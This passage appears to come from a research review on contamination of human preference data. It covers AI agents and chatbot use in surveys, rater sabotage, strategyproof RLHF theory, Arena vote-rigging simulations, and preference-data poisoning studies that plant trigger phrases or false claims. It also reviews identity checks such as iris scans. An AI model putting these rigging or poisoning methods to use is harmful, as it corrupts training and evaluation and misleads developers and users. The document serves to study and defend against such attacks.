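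The tool's own test results also limit what the study can show. The tool correctly flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and none of the 124 completed by people. With only 124 human surveys, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 2.4% (at 95% confidence), so a platform where the tool flags under 1% may have a few agents or none. The 125 AI surveys came from just five agents, each taking the survey 25 times, so the test is weak evidence that the tool would catch other agents. The study would have counted any agent the tool missed as a person who gave good answers. The study also used participants with high approval ratings, who had the best records on their platforms.

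*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures. The researchers developed tests that separated verified humans from three AI agents, then used them on seven platforms. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed, compared with 2.4% of people who took the tests in person. The Association for Psychological Science gives the failure rates as about 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on MTurk.

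If the tests caught every agent and wrongly flagged 2.4% of humans online too, a 6% failure rate would mean that about 3.7% of participants were agents. That is still several times Gordon and colleagues' figure for platforms other than MTurk. Part of the gap may exist because the two teams' tests detect different things. A person who copies a chatbot's answers by hand uses an ordinary browser, so Prolific's tool should pass them, but they could well fail a test based on their answers.

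Both teams found by far the most trouble on MTurk, so the choice of supplier makes a large difference. Their findings are less useful for judging how common AI agents are now. Gordon said he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead. Westwood called his results a lower bound, and he got them with a much weaker model than today's.

### People who submit a chatbot's answers

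*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on chatbot use. The researchers obtained the ChatGPT histories and past study records of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and looked for conversations that took place while a study was open. They then used an AI model to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of the answer. Its classifications matched a human reviewer's on 88 of 100 test cases.

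Of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, 1% involved help from ChatGPT. Counting every submission that overlapped with any ChatGPT message would raise this only to 1.8%. But these figures leave out other chatbots, and about three quarters of the workers used another chatbot more than once a month.

Of the 408 people, 68% had submitted AI-assisted work at least once, but 21 of them produced 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. The published figures imply that even these 21 used ChatGPT on only about 6% of their submissions, so a collector who spot-checked one or two would usually find nothing wrong.

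About half of the assisted submissions involved ratings, choices or other fixed answers, and 55% involved attitudes, evaluations or other personal responses. So some people ask a chatbot for an opinion even when they could give their own with a single click. Prolific's detector for AI-written text covers only open-ended answers, so it would not check ratings or choices.

Other researchers have published much higher figures. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026), Asher, Gold and colleagues recorded keystrokes to look for participants who pasted text or typed far fewer characters than they submitted. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) covers research in which participants reported their own AI use. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes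 answers one laboratory received that were wordy or contained signs of AI use, such as a remark about not feeling confusion as humans do.

| Source | Evidence | What the figure covers | Share with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | Donated ChatGPT histories | 712,930 submissions of all kinds | 1% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Direct question to 504 workers | Ever used AI on a study | 11% |
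| Asher and colleagues | Keystroke records | 928 participants in three studies | About 9%, including other outside help |
| Zulkey | Participants' own reports | Ever used AI to answer questions | About a third |
| *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution* | Signs of AI in submissions | One laboratory's studies | Up to 45% |

These figures conflict less than they seem to, because some count people who have ever used AI and others count pieces of work. Definitions also differ. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) counts a respondent who had AI help with just one open-ended answer. Researchers also tend to look for AI where they expect it, in long written tasks, while Sehgal and colleagues included everything their workers did.

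AI training often involves such long written tasks. OpenAI's contractors summarise conversations and write criticisms of replies, so the 1% figure probably understates the problem there. AI help was also more likely on longer tasks in Sehgal and colleagues' data.

Fake participation can be hard to see in the results. The participants Asher and colleagues flagged did better than the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, a gap that would put the average flagged participant ahead of about 93% of the rest. They were also more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant, which may mean one person was answering through several accounts. Lin (2026) argues in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* that researchers can no longer take careful, coherent answers as evidence of good data.

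### Dismissals at OpenAI's contractors

The best evidence from AI training is a September 2026 news report by Cox on dismissed contractors. Cox spoke to three people working on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand contractors, and obtained internal documents. Two of them said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one of those two said it happened "all the time". A contractor who admitted using AI shared what they presented as their own termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. The contractor described the work as joyless and said they had needed a boost.

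Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that hires people to train AI models. Mercor told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. According to the documents, contractors who review other people's work must not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. Instead, these reviewers look for signs such as repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and must not tell the suspect what raised their suspicion.

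A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. They wanted to sabotage the training but doubted it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating answers. Cox does not report that anyone noticed or that the contractor lost their job.

Cox withheld all four names because the contractors were not allowed to speak to reporters. Testimony like this can show that something happens, especially when other evidence supports it. The internal documents and Mercor's statement make it very likely that contractors use AI and lose work over it. The account of sabotage rests only on one person's word.

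The report can't be used to estimate how common either behaviour is. People who contact a journalist are not a random sample, and the contractor who said that "tons" of people had been caught was giving an impression. Dismissals are a poor measure of AI use because they miss everyone who avoids suspicion. They may also include some honest people, since someone who works fast and often uses dashes fits part of the description.

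### Careless clicking

Careless answers were much more common than AI-written ones in the largest recent test of an open survey marketplace. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports on a November 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 American adults who had signed themselves up to take surveys for small rewards. Mercer asked them about four things that almost nobody could have done. Six percent said they used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had made up, and 8% said they had served on a type of icebreaker of which only two were ever built. Nine percent said they had received payments in 2023 from a government agency that closed in 1920, and 10% said they had been to the International Space Station.

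At least one of these questions got a yes from 18% of respondents. Only 1% gave a written answer that looked AI-generated, although subtler ones could have escaped notice. Six years earlier, *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues, 2020) examined the same problem for Pew. Courthouse News' *Study Finds Online Surveys Vulnerable to Bad Data* gives the figure from that study as 4% to 7%. The 2020 study used different tests, so its lower figure is not good evidence that the problem has grown.

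Some of the people who said yes were probably trying to qualify for the survey rather than answering carelessly, since surveys often begin with screening questions and a yes improves the chance of getting in. Mercer suggests that false claims to be young or Hispanic may have the same motive, because researchers particularly want respondents from those groups. Collectors who pay for hard-to-find groups to balance a model's contributors could create the same incentive.

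Careless people also tend to pick whatever comes first. In one question, 43% chose the option that undocumented immigrants should not be allowed to stay legally when it was listed first, and 34% chose it when it was listed last. Across 13 questions, the average difference was seven points. A collector who asks people to compare two AI answers can randomize the order of the answers so this habit doesn't favour either model.

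Randomising the order of answers doesn't remove every shortcut. Pew did this when it asked how people had voted in 2024, but Trump still led Harris by 29 points among respondents whose written answers made no sense or looked AI-generated. In an earlier Pew study, respondents who said yes to nearly everything claimed to have backed Biden in 2020 by margins of 34 to 51 points, so the 2024 result doesn't reflect a general preference for Republicans. Mercer thinks many of these respondents just named the winner. Careless raters of AI answers could also share a shortcut, such as always choosing the longer answer, and their errors would then add up instead of cancelling out.

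Careless answers distort results most for views that few people hold. If a few percent of answers are careless, a rare opinion can look several times more common than it is. A 2023 poll by *The Economist* and YouGov suggested that one in five young Americans believed the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) judged the poll almost certainly wrong, pointing to bogus respondents. Careless ratings could also exaggerate how many people prefer AI answers that almost everyone dislikes.

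### People who answer strategically

The contractor who picked the worst answers is an extreme case of deliberate misreporting. Experiments show milder forms are common when people know a system is learning from them.

Treiman, Ho and Kool, in *The Consequences of AI Training on Human Decision-Making* (2024), had people play a game in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. People who knew their choices would train an AI to make proposals rejected more unfair offers than people who did not know. They did this even when they would not benefit from the AI's training.

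Cen, Ilyas and colleagues found a similar effect in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), using a music player they had built. They told some listeners that the player based its recommendations mainly on likes and dislikes, and told others that it based them on how long people listened. Those told about likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much. Nearly half of the participants also said they adjusted their behaviour in everyday life to influence recommendations.

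Neither experiment involved choosing between a chatbot's answers, but some people who used ChatGPT's feedback buttons very likely thought this way. Whether this harms the data depends on what the developer wants to know. Someone who turns down money to teach an AI fairness is making a value judgment, because they are giving up their own interest to express a view about how the AI should behave. But their answer would mislead a developer who wants to predict what they would choose for themselves.

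### Does payment attract it?

Survey fraud can be profitable. Westwood estimated that his agent could complete a typical survey for about five cents and collect $1.50. Litman's team found people who already made money from surveys by pretending to be someone else. But we can't infer from this how many people commit fraud, or whether higher pay would attract more of them.

Pew's comparison of different panels suggests that payment alone is not enough to attract fake participation. In a 2023 study, 8% of people from open survey sites answered yes to at least 10 of 16 questions, most of which were about uncommon things. On panels whose organisers had picked people at random, 1% to 2% did. Those panels usually pay their members too, as Pew does. The important difference is that people can't sign themselves up for a randomly selected panel or join it several times. Anyone looking for easy money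 can apply to an open site, and they can get more paid work by opening extra accounts.

The evidence on the amount of pay is mixed. Sehgal and colleagues found that people were more likely to use AI help on better-paid studies, even after accounting for how long each study took. This is only a correlation, as better-paid studies may also be harder or need more writing, which may lead people to use a chatbot. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Mason and Watts randomly varied the pay for image-sorting and word-puzzle tasks on MTurk and found that higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. That experiment came long before chatbots, and its tasks had right answers.

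Paying too little also has risks. Sulik thought Webb and Tangney's participants had little reason to concentrate because they were paid little for a long, boring questionnaire. Gordon and colleagues found that panels that recruit their own members produced better data than marketplaces that pass on other companies' respondents. These panels cost more per response but the least per usable response. This doesn't show that better wages produce better answers, though, because the price a data collector pays is not the same as what a respondent earns.

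Working conditions can also make a conscientious person look careless. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes a survey that a union and an advocacy group ran of 160 US data workers. Their median pay was $15 an hour. More than half of those who had a target time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% regularly got tasks they hadn't been trained for. The organisers campaign for better conditions, and their respondents may not be typical. But a rater who has too little time to read two long answers may well skim them and pick one, however much the work pays.

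Payment is more likely to attract bad work if people are paid even when their work is bad. On Prolific, researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions and 99.7% of others. Sehgal and colleagues identified 60 cases in which the instructions clearly banned AI and a researcher had decided whether to pay. The researchers paid in all 60. Mercor's contractors risk losing their jobs if they use AI, and some use it anyway, but nobody outside the company can tell how many others the threat has deterred.

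No published experiment appears to have tested whether payment brings more fake, careless or strategic judgments into AI preference data. A developer could test this by randomly assigning new raters different rates of pay, then comparing how often they used AI and how consistently they judged repeated comparisons. The experiment would also need unpaid volunteers to rate the same answers, because paid raters and people who click a thumbs-down for free normally judge different things.

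## How few dishonest or duplicate contributors can change what a model learns?

One contractor Cox interviewed picked the worst answers on purpose but doubted it did much harm, because hundreds of other people were rating too. Whether the contractor was right depends on how the collector combines the judgments and what share one person supplies.

### One exaggerating contributor

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider *k* contributors who each want the model to suit them. They assume that a person's satisfaction with an answer is a weighted sum of its features, such as length, warmth or detail, and that people differ in their weights. Each contributor compares *n* pairs of answers. Honest contributors choose according to their real weights, with Bradley-Terry randomness, while strategic ones choose as if they had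 different weights. The collector wants the model that gives the group the highest average satisfaction, or welfare. A method is strategyproof if nobody can expect to get a model that suits them better by faking their weights, whatever the others do.

Two earlier methods for learning from people with different tastes fail this test. One of them, Pessimistic Social Welfare, estimates each person's weights separately and picks the model with the highest average satisfaction, after allowing for uncertainty. A single strategic contributor can pretend to care a great deal about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone and, in the worst case, push welfare almost to zero even though a nearly ideal model was available.

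Suppose five contributors choose between two styles of answer. Style A is worth 1 to four of them and 0 to the fifth, while style B is worth 1 to the fifth and 0 to the rest. The averages are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, so A should win. But style B always comes with bullet points, which nobody cares about. If the fifth contributor chooses as though bullet points were worth 4, B's average rises to (1 + 4) / 5 = 1, and B wins. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a worth of 4 means choosing the bulleted answer 98% of the time when two answers are otherwise equal, which the collector would probably mistake for a genuine strong preference.

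Developers usually pool everyone's choices and fit one set of scores to them, so a contributor's influence depends on how many comparisons they make. The proof about Pessimistic Social Welfare doesn't cover pooled training, but Kleine Buening and colleagues cite earlier research showing that pooled training can also give people a reason to misreport their preferences.

### Why a strategyproof method can do so badly

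A collector could insist on a strategyproof method, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case every such method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible welfare, where *k* is the number of contributors. With 40 contributors, as many as OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, that is 2.5%, and collecting more comparisons doesn't raise this limit.

The proof treats the choice of a model as an election in which the possible answers are the candidates. It then applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting. By this theorem, a voting rule that nobody can gain by gaming must either always pick one fixed voter's favourite or only ever choose between the same two candidates.

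Suppose one fixed contributor decides which answer the rule picks. That person values answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.99, while everyone else values A at 0 and B at 1. The rule picks A, so average satisfaction across the *k* contributors is 1/*k*, although picking B would have made it almost 1. If the rule only considers A and B, everyone might find both nearly worthless and want a third answer.

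These are extreme cases. When contributors mostly agree, following one of them does little harm. The theorem shows that no strategyproof method can guarantee good results for every mix of tastes, but it doesn't show how badly such a method would do with real contributors.

### The median as a partial escape

Exaggerated scores move the median, or middle value, much less easily than the mean, or average. Suppose five people give scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The mean and the median are both 3. If the person who gave 5 reports 100 instead, the mean jumps to 22 but the median stays at 3. That person could change the median only by reporting a score below 3, which would lower it when they want it higher.

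Kleine Buening and colleagues build on this idea with a training method they call the pessimistic median. It estimates the weight each contributor gives each feature, with a margin of error, then takes the median weight for each feature across all contributors. Because the individual weights are uncertain, many medians are possible. The method picks the model that would do best if the least favourable median were true.

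The margins of error leave some room for gaming, so the method is only approximately strategyproof. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the most a contributor can gain by lying is about

κ × √(d / n)

where *d* is the number of features and *n* the number of comparisons per person. The factor κ is small when those comparisons cover the full range of ways the model might behave. Four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain. If everyone is honest, welfare falls short of the best possible by at most about

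√(d / k) + κ* × k × √(d / n)

where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best model's behaviour. Adding contributors shrinks the first term but increases the second, unless each person also makes more comparisons. Doubling the group requires four times as many comparisons per person just to keep the second term steady.

This guarantee may be too weak to be useful at the scale of real datasets. Community Alignment has 3,603 contributors (*k*) with a median of 67 comparisons each (*n*). Even with a single feature (*d* = 1), *k* × √(*d* / *n*) would be about 440, while satisfaction is measured on a scale of about 1. The method might still work well in practice, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

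Both results treat satisfaction as a weighted sum of features that the collector knows in advance. The median method escapes the 1/*k* limit because it also assumes that models can be built with any combination of those features, so that changing one never forces a change in another. The bullet-point example breaks this assumption, since style B always includes bullets. The median would still have ignored the fifth contributor's pretence, because the other four give bullets no weight, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

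The welfare result also assumes that the median is close to the average in a large group, which it may not be when a minority feels strongly. If three people value a feature at 1 and two value it at −10, the median is 1 and the average is −3.4. The median method would give the group the feature and make it worse off on average, even though everyone reported their values honestly.

### What duplicate accounts do to the median

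All of this assumes *k* different people. Even if a rule gives people no reason to lie, they can still have a reason to open more accounts. In the earlier example with honest scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, adding four fake accounts that each give a 10 raises the median from 3 to 5. Two more fakes would raise it to 10. Every two fake accounts move the median past one real person's score, so adding 100 fakes to 1,000 real contributors would move it from about the 500th score to the 550th.

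A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by voting under extra names, and it satisfies participation if nobody does worse by voting than by not voting. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) proves that any rule with both properties must be anonymous, meaning that the result doesn't depend on who cast which vote. It also proves that no such rule can treat all the options equally if voters may rank them in any order.

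The two-option case shows how restrictive this is. Suppose a group is voting between A and B, and one more supporter of A joins. Participation means that the extra vote can't make the result worse for that person. It can't make the result better either, because then someone who already supports A could gain by casting the same vote under a false name. The extra vote therefore doesn't change the result.

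The same is true of every further vote, so the result can depend only on whether anyone supports A and whether anyone supports B. A vote of 55 to 45 must have the same result as a vote of 1 to 99. If A wins whenever people disagree, B can win only when everyone supports it. Tossing a coin whenever people disagree would treat A and B equally but still ignore how many people support each.

A collector who wants to know how many people prefer an answer can't use such a rule. The proof assumes that anyone can add names freely and that the collector can't tell which are false. The practical alternatives are therefore to check who people are or to make extra accounts costly.

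### Vote rigging on Arena

Arena, the site where volunteers choose between two anonymous models' answers, is the most closely studied open vote on AI. A high rank on its leaderboard is valuable publicity. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology news site, says that Arena raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion and claims tens of millions of visitors a month. Arena has also added a ranking of how well models behave, which covers problems such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

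Arena uses the votes mainly to rank models, but the data can also influence training. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), states that Arena shares conversations with developers who test unreleased models on the site, to help them improve those models.

Arena calculates its scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, so every model's score depends on its rivals' scores. A false vote can therefore help a model that wasn't in the comparison by lowering a competitor's score. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) traces this weakness to the Borda count, a voting rule that, much like Bradley-Terry, rewards each candidate for every rival ranked below it. Kiribati uses the Borda count in some elections, and researchers have documented successful strategic voting there.

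To rig a vote, an attacker has to know which models wrote the anonymous answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, could recognise a chosen model's answers more than 95% of the time from simple word counts. They then simulated an attacker who voted only when the chosen model appeared. Moving a model from fifth place to fourth took 322 votes, and moving it to first took 3,127. Because the model appeared so rarely, the attacker needed about 18,000 conversations in the first case and 206,000 in the second.

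Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated an attacker who used every comparison to promote a chosen model, including comparisons between other models. They worked with about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. A few hundred rigged votes were enough to raise a model's rank. With 20,000 rigged votes, a little over 1% of the total, the six models tested rose about ten places on average, from around 92nd to 82nd. Attackers who voted only in comparisons that included the chosen model raised it about four places.

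Those results assumed the attacker always knew which models were competing. When half the comparisons stayed anonymous, the gain fell to between four and six places. In a smaller but more realistic simulation, with 25 models and an imperfect program for recognising them, the average gain was three or five places, depending on the attacker's method. When other users cast 100,000 honest votes at the same time, the gain shrank by only about one place.

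False votes change a model's score much more when it has few votes. Arena lists a new model once it has at least 1,000 votes. On its scale, a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one that the higher-scoring model wins. If a new model has won half of its 1,000 votes against average opponents, 100 false wins would bring it to 600 wins out of 1,100 and add about 32 points. The same 100 votes would add less than half a point to a model with 77,509 votes, the total for one of the leading models in Huang and colleagues' data. Both estimates assume that the other models' scores stay fixed. A model just below a cluster of close rivals can pass several of them with a small gain.

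*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) looked for the votes whose removal would most change a ranking. It found that removing very few could change the order at the top, both on Arena and on other platforms that compare images, web designs or search results. When models are this close, their order means little even if every vote is genuine.

### Honest votes on chosen questions

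An attacker can also skew the ranking without casting any dishonest votes. Fleisig and colleagues tested this on more than 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. They simulated users who asked questions only in areas where their favourite model does well, and then voted sincerely. Some models rose by 15 places, including one that went from 33rd to 18th with extra comparisons in Hungarian. As few as 500 added comparisons could change a model's rank.

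The voter in this attack could be a real person with one account who gives an honest opinion in their own words, so the usual checks on contributors would not detect anything wrong. The distortion comes from the mix of questions, and it can be remedied by grouping similar questions and giving each group a fixed weight. Collectors of training data face the same problem whenever contributors choose what to ask.

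On the same data, up to 10,000 dishonest votes, about a tenth of the total, raised models by as many as 20 places. Dishonest votes making up less than 2% of the total were enough to raise a model two or three places.

### How safe is Arena now?

The number of rigged votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, according to Fleisig and colleagues. Arena's main text leaderboard now has more than 5 million votes. If the 2% figure applied there, moving a model up two or three places could take up to 100,000 rigged votes. Arena's leaderboards for coding and search have closer to 100,000 votes in total, so about 2,000 rigged votes could be enough.

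Nobody has shown that such an attack would get past Arena's defences. The researchers all ran their simulations on stored votes, partly to avoid corrupting the live rankings. In January 2025, Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempts at manipulation. At the time, it already limited how fast people could vote, used tools to block bots and detect malicious users, and was adding logins and another bot test. It also discards votes when an answer reveals the model's name. Arena's April 2026 policy explains how it selects models and calculates scores but doesn't describe its current checks on voters.

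Filtering suspicious votes has had mixed results. Min and colleagues removed about 80% of the gain from a crude attack by suspending users who gave the same response too many times in a row. They also tried discarding any vote against a model that had more than a 70% chance of winning, but the more sophisticated attacks still gained six or seven places. This filter would also discard many honest votes, since a model with a 70% chance of winning should lose 30% of the time.

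To counter dishonest voting, Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking for accounts whose votes always help the same model, and possibly requiring voters to log in and verify themselves. They concede that an attacker could still hide by spreading votes over many people or cheating only some of the time. They know of no leaderboard that protects against selective questions.

### Poisoned training data

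Data poisoning means adding bad examples to a training set to change the resulting model. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), an early test on preference data, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues tried to make a model mention a particular company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, favourably or unfavourably. They added 2,000 poisoned comparisons to one dataset (4.6% of its original size) and 3,500 to another (1%).

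Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if at least 10% of answers contained the desired mention after three rounds of training. By that standard, 18 of 24 attacks succeeded. In 10 of the 12 attempts at favourable mentions, almost every answer contained one. Unfavourable mentions were harder to plant. The poisoned reward models were as accurate as clean ones on ordinary comparisons, so a routine test would not have revealed the problem. A clean reward model rarely chose the planted answers until they had become very common. The researchers therefore recommend using separate sources for the reward model's data and for the example answers that train the main model.

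In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models of up to 32 billion parameters. They altered 3% of the HH-RLHF dataset to make models mention a brand or political subject whenever a certain phrase appeared in the question. Averaged over four subjects, the increase in mentions ranged from under 1 percentage point for one model to 82 for another. Without the phrase, the models behaved almost normally. Larger models weren't reliably safer. In one family, the average increase was 8 points for the smallest model and 78 for one nearly 30 times its size.

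They also varied the share of poisoned data from 0.01% to 5% and found that mentions grew roughly exponentially. For one model and the word "Tesla", their formula multiplies mentions by about 4.7 for each extra percentage point of poisoned data. The formula is rough: at 3% it predicts mentions in about 6% of answers, while the main experiment found an increase of 65 percentage points. At 0.01%, the lowest share tested, it predicts that an already tiny number of mentions rises by less than 2%. That gives little support to Fu and colleagues' conclusion that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model.

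In both studies, the attacker could write or edit the answers in the dataset. That is realistic for a public file that anyone can alter and republish, but most contributors only choose between answers that a model wrote.

### Can one user's ratings plant a false claim?

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies a much less powerful attacker, an ordinary user who can ask questions and give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down but can't write the model's answers. The user gets the model to make a false statement, then gives it a thumbs-up. Hillel and colleagues simulated this by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them malicious.

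One attack tried to teach a model a false description of a made-up animal called a wag. The model chose that description in 5% of multiple-choice questions before the attack and in up to 65% afterwards. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

The effect was much weaker when the researchers simply asked the model what a wag was. Even with 2,000 malicious ratings out of 5,000, the model still answered from what it had learned before. In a preliminary test with 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. People usually ask chatbots open questions, so this result is more relevant, and it is far less alarming. A different training method also had a weaker effect, with the false claim appearing in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones.

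Bad programming habits were easier to teach. With 200 malicious ratings, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than teaching it a new fact that contradicts what it has already learned.

They did not test a commercial system, and a company might notice one account submitting hundreds of odd ratings. But companies do train on users' clicks, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025, and someone with many accounts could submit a few ratings from each.

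| Experiment | Bad data | What the attacker controlled | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | 20,000 votes added to about 1.7 million | Votes | Average rise of about 10 places out of 129 |
| Fleisig and colleagues | Up to 10,000 votes added to about 100,000 | Votes | Rise of up to 20 places out of 55 |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | 1% or 4.6% of comparisons | Answers and choices | Success in 18 of 24 cases |
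| Fu and colleagues | 3% of comparisons | Questions, answers and choices | Mentions up by 1 to 82 points, depending on the model |
| Hillel and colleagues | 200 of 2,000 ratings | Questions and ratings | False claim up from 5% to 65% in multiple choice, no clear effect in open answers |

### When does honest data drown out the bad?

Hillel and colleagues found that the number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share. In a test with false financial news, adding 100 malicious ratings to 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate of false answers on multiple-choice questions from 34% to 73%. On Arena, by contrast, an attacker needs more votes as the number of honest votes grows.

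These findings are compatible. Honest votes on Arena concern the same models as the false ones, so they pull the scores back. But rating a recipe or a cover letter doesn't correct a false claim about the stock market. A large dataset therefore protects questions that many honest people have judged much better than it protects obscure ones. Collectors could reduce the risk by having several independent people judge each question, as Meta did for part of Community Alignment, but most preference data has only one judgment per question.

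### How many people would it take?

The number depends mainly on the size of the workforce. If InstructGPT's 40 contractors had shared the comparisons equally, each would have supplied 2.5% of them. In HH-RLHF, 3% of the data is about 5,000 comparisons, or the work of three or four average contributors. Those shares are within the range that changed models in the poisoning experiments, although contributors who can't edit the answers would probably have less effect.

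In Community Alignment, 3% of the comparisons is about 7,000, or as many as 108 average contributors would make. It is hard to imagine 108 strangers independently pushing the same false preference, but one person with 108 accounts could do it, and each account would look like an average contributor's.

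## How can a collector check that each contributor is one real person?

To stop one person from running 108 accounts, the collector has to establish that a human holds each account and that nobody holds two. CAPTCHAs, the picture and text puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, test only whether a user is human, and they no longer do so reliably. *Personhood Credentials* (Ide and Sharma, 2025) cites one study in which fewer than half of users solved a CAPTCHA on the first try, and another in which bots were faster and more accurate than humans.

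Stronger checks rely on evidence that is hard to get for a second identity, such as a passport or an iris scan. They all exclude some honest people and require somebody to keep records.

| Check | Records it requires | Who can't easily take part |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document and face video | Images of the document, facial measurements | People without valid papers, or unwilling to send them |
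| Account history and device checks | Device identifiers, network addresses, past activity | Newcomers, people who share a computer |
| Iris scan | An encrypted code computed from the iris | People far from a scanner, or in countries that forbid it |
| Vouching by acquaintances | A map of who knows whom | Newcomers, isolated people, small closed groups |
| Simultaneous meetings in person | A count of the tokens given out | People who can't travel or get time off |
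| Score from several weak signals | A list of linked accounts and documents | People with little online history |

### Identity documents and face videos

Outlier is a website where freelancers write prompts, rank chatbot answers and correct what AI models produce. It belongs to Scale AI, a US data-labelling company whose clients include Meta and OpenAI, according to *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026). New contributors give their name, address, phone number and tax details. They also send images of a government identity document and a video of their face to Persona, a verification company, so that it can compare the two.

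A match shows that either someone who resembles the photo or a convincing imitation was in front of the camera. Ide and Sharma cite research in which people were only about 66% accurate at spotting audiovisual deepfakes.

A match doesn't show that the person has only one account, so the collector must also compare each new document or face with those of existing contributors. This requires keeping that data. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Outlier's privacy policy of March 2026 lets Scale hold verification data for up to two years after a contributor's last interaction. Deleting the data sooner would reduce the harm from a leak, but the collector couldn't then recognise a banned contributor who enrolled again.

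False identities seem to be cheap. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters joined Facebook and WhatsApp groups that trade in accounts for AI training work. One seller asked $70 for an Outlier account that he said paid $35 an hour. Another person offered access to an Indian account for $25. Indian accounts are worth less because Outlier pays according to local wages. These are only asking prices, and the first seller took $100 from the reporters, demanded another $50 and never handed over an account.

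### Account histories and device checks

The account histories and device checks that survey companies already use against bots can also expose duplicate accounts. Two accounts that always log in from the same laptop probably have one owner, although they could belong to a couple who share it. A long record of consistent answers makes a crude bot unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a second account, because a patient person with two phones can build up two records.

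An attacker who doesn't want to spend months building a work history can look for an account that already has one. AlgorithmWatch found Prolific accounts for sale alongside Outlier accounts.

### Iris scans and World ID

An iris scan tests uniqueness more directly than a document does, since a dual citizen can have two passports. World (formerly Worldcoin), which OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, uses a device called the Orb to photograph people's irises. Each person's iris pattern is distinct, so someone who comes back for a second World ID should match their first scan.

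Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, reports that World encrypts the identities of the people it scans so that the company can't read them, and that it has no central database of individuals. Some encrypted record must still remain, because the system needs something to compare with a new scan to recognise a returning person. After being scanned, a person confirms their identity to a website with an app and their phone's camera.

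The cost of faking an iris is unclear. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman) quotes World's white paper, which expects that determined attackers may fool or compromise an Orb. If someone's iris data leaked, they couldn't replace it like a password.

World ID has spread quickly among companies. When the World Foundation raised $52 million by selling its digital tokens in July 2026, Zoom, Docusign, Okta and Tinder were among the services connecting to World ID, according to Dina's *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (2026). In October, World announced that several financial companies, including Bain Capital and VanEck Funds, were adopting it too. According to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026), people still have to visit an Orb to prove that they are human, so the app's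 wide availability overstates how many people could use it to join a project.

Regulators have restricted the scans in some countries. In January 2026 Tools for Humanity, the company that operates World, emailed Spain's data protection authority about its activities there. AEPD's *Advertencia* (2026) reproduces the email. The company intended to restart scanning in Barcelona, and on February 13 the authority warned it that the plan could violate the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks* stresses that the warning was preventive, not a fine or a finding that the company had broken the law. Three days after the warning, MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026) reported that it had delayed the relaunch.

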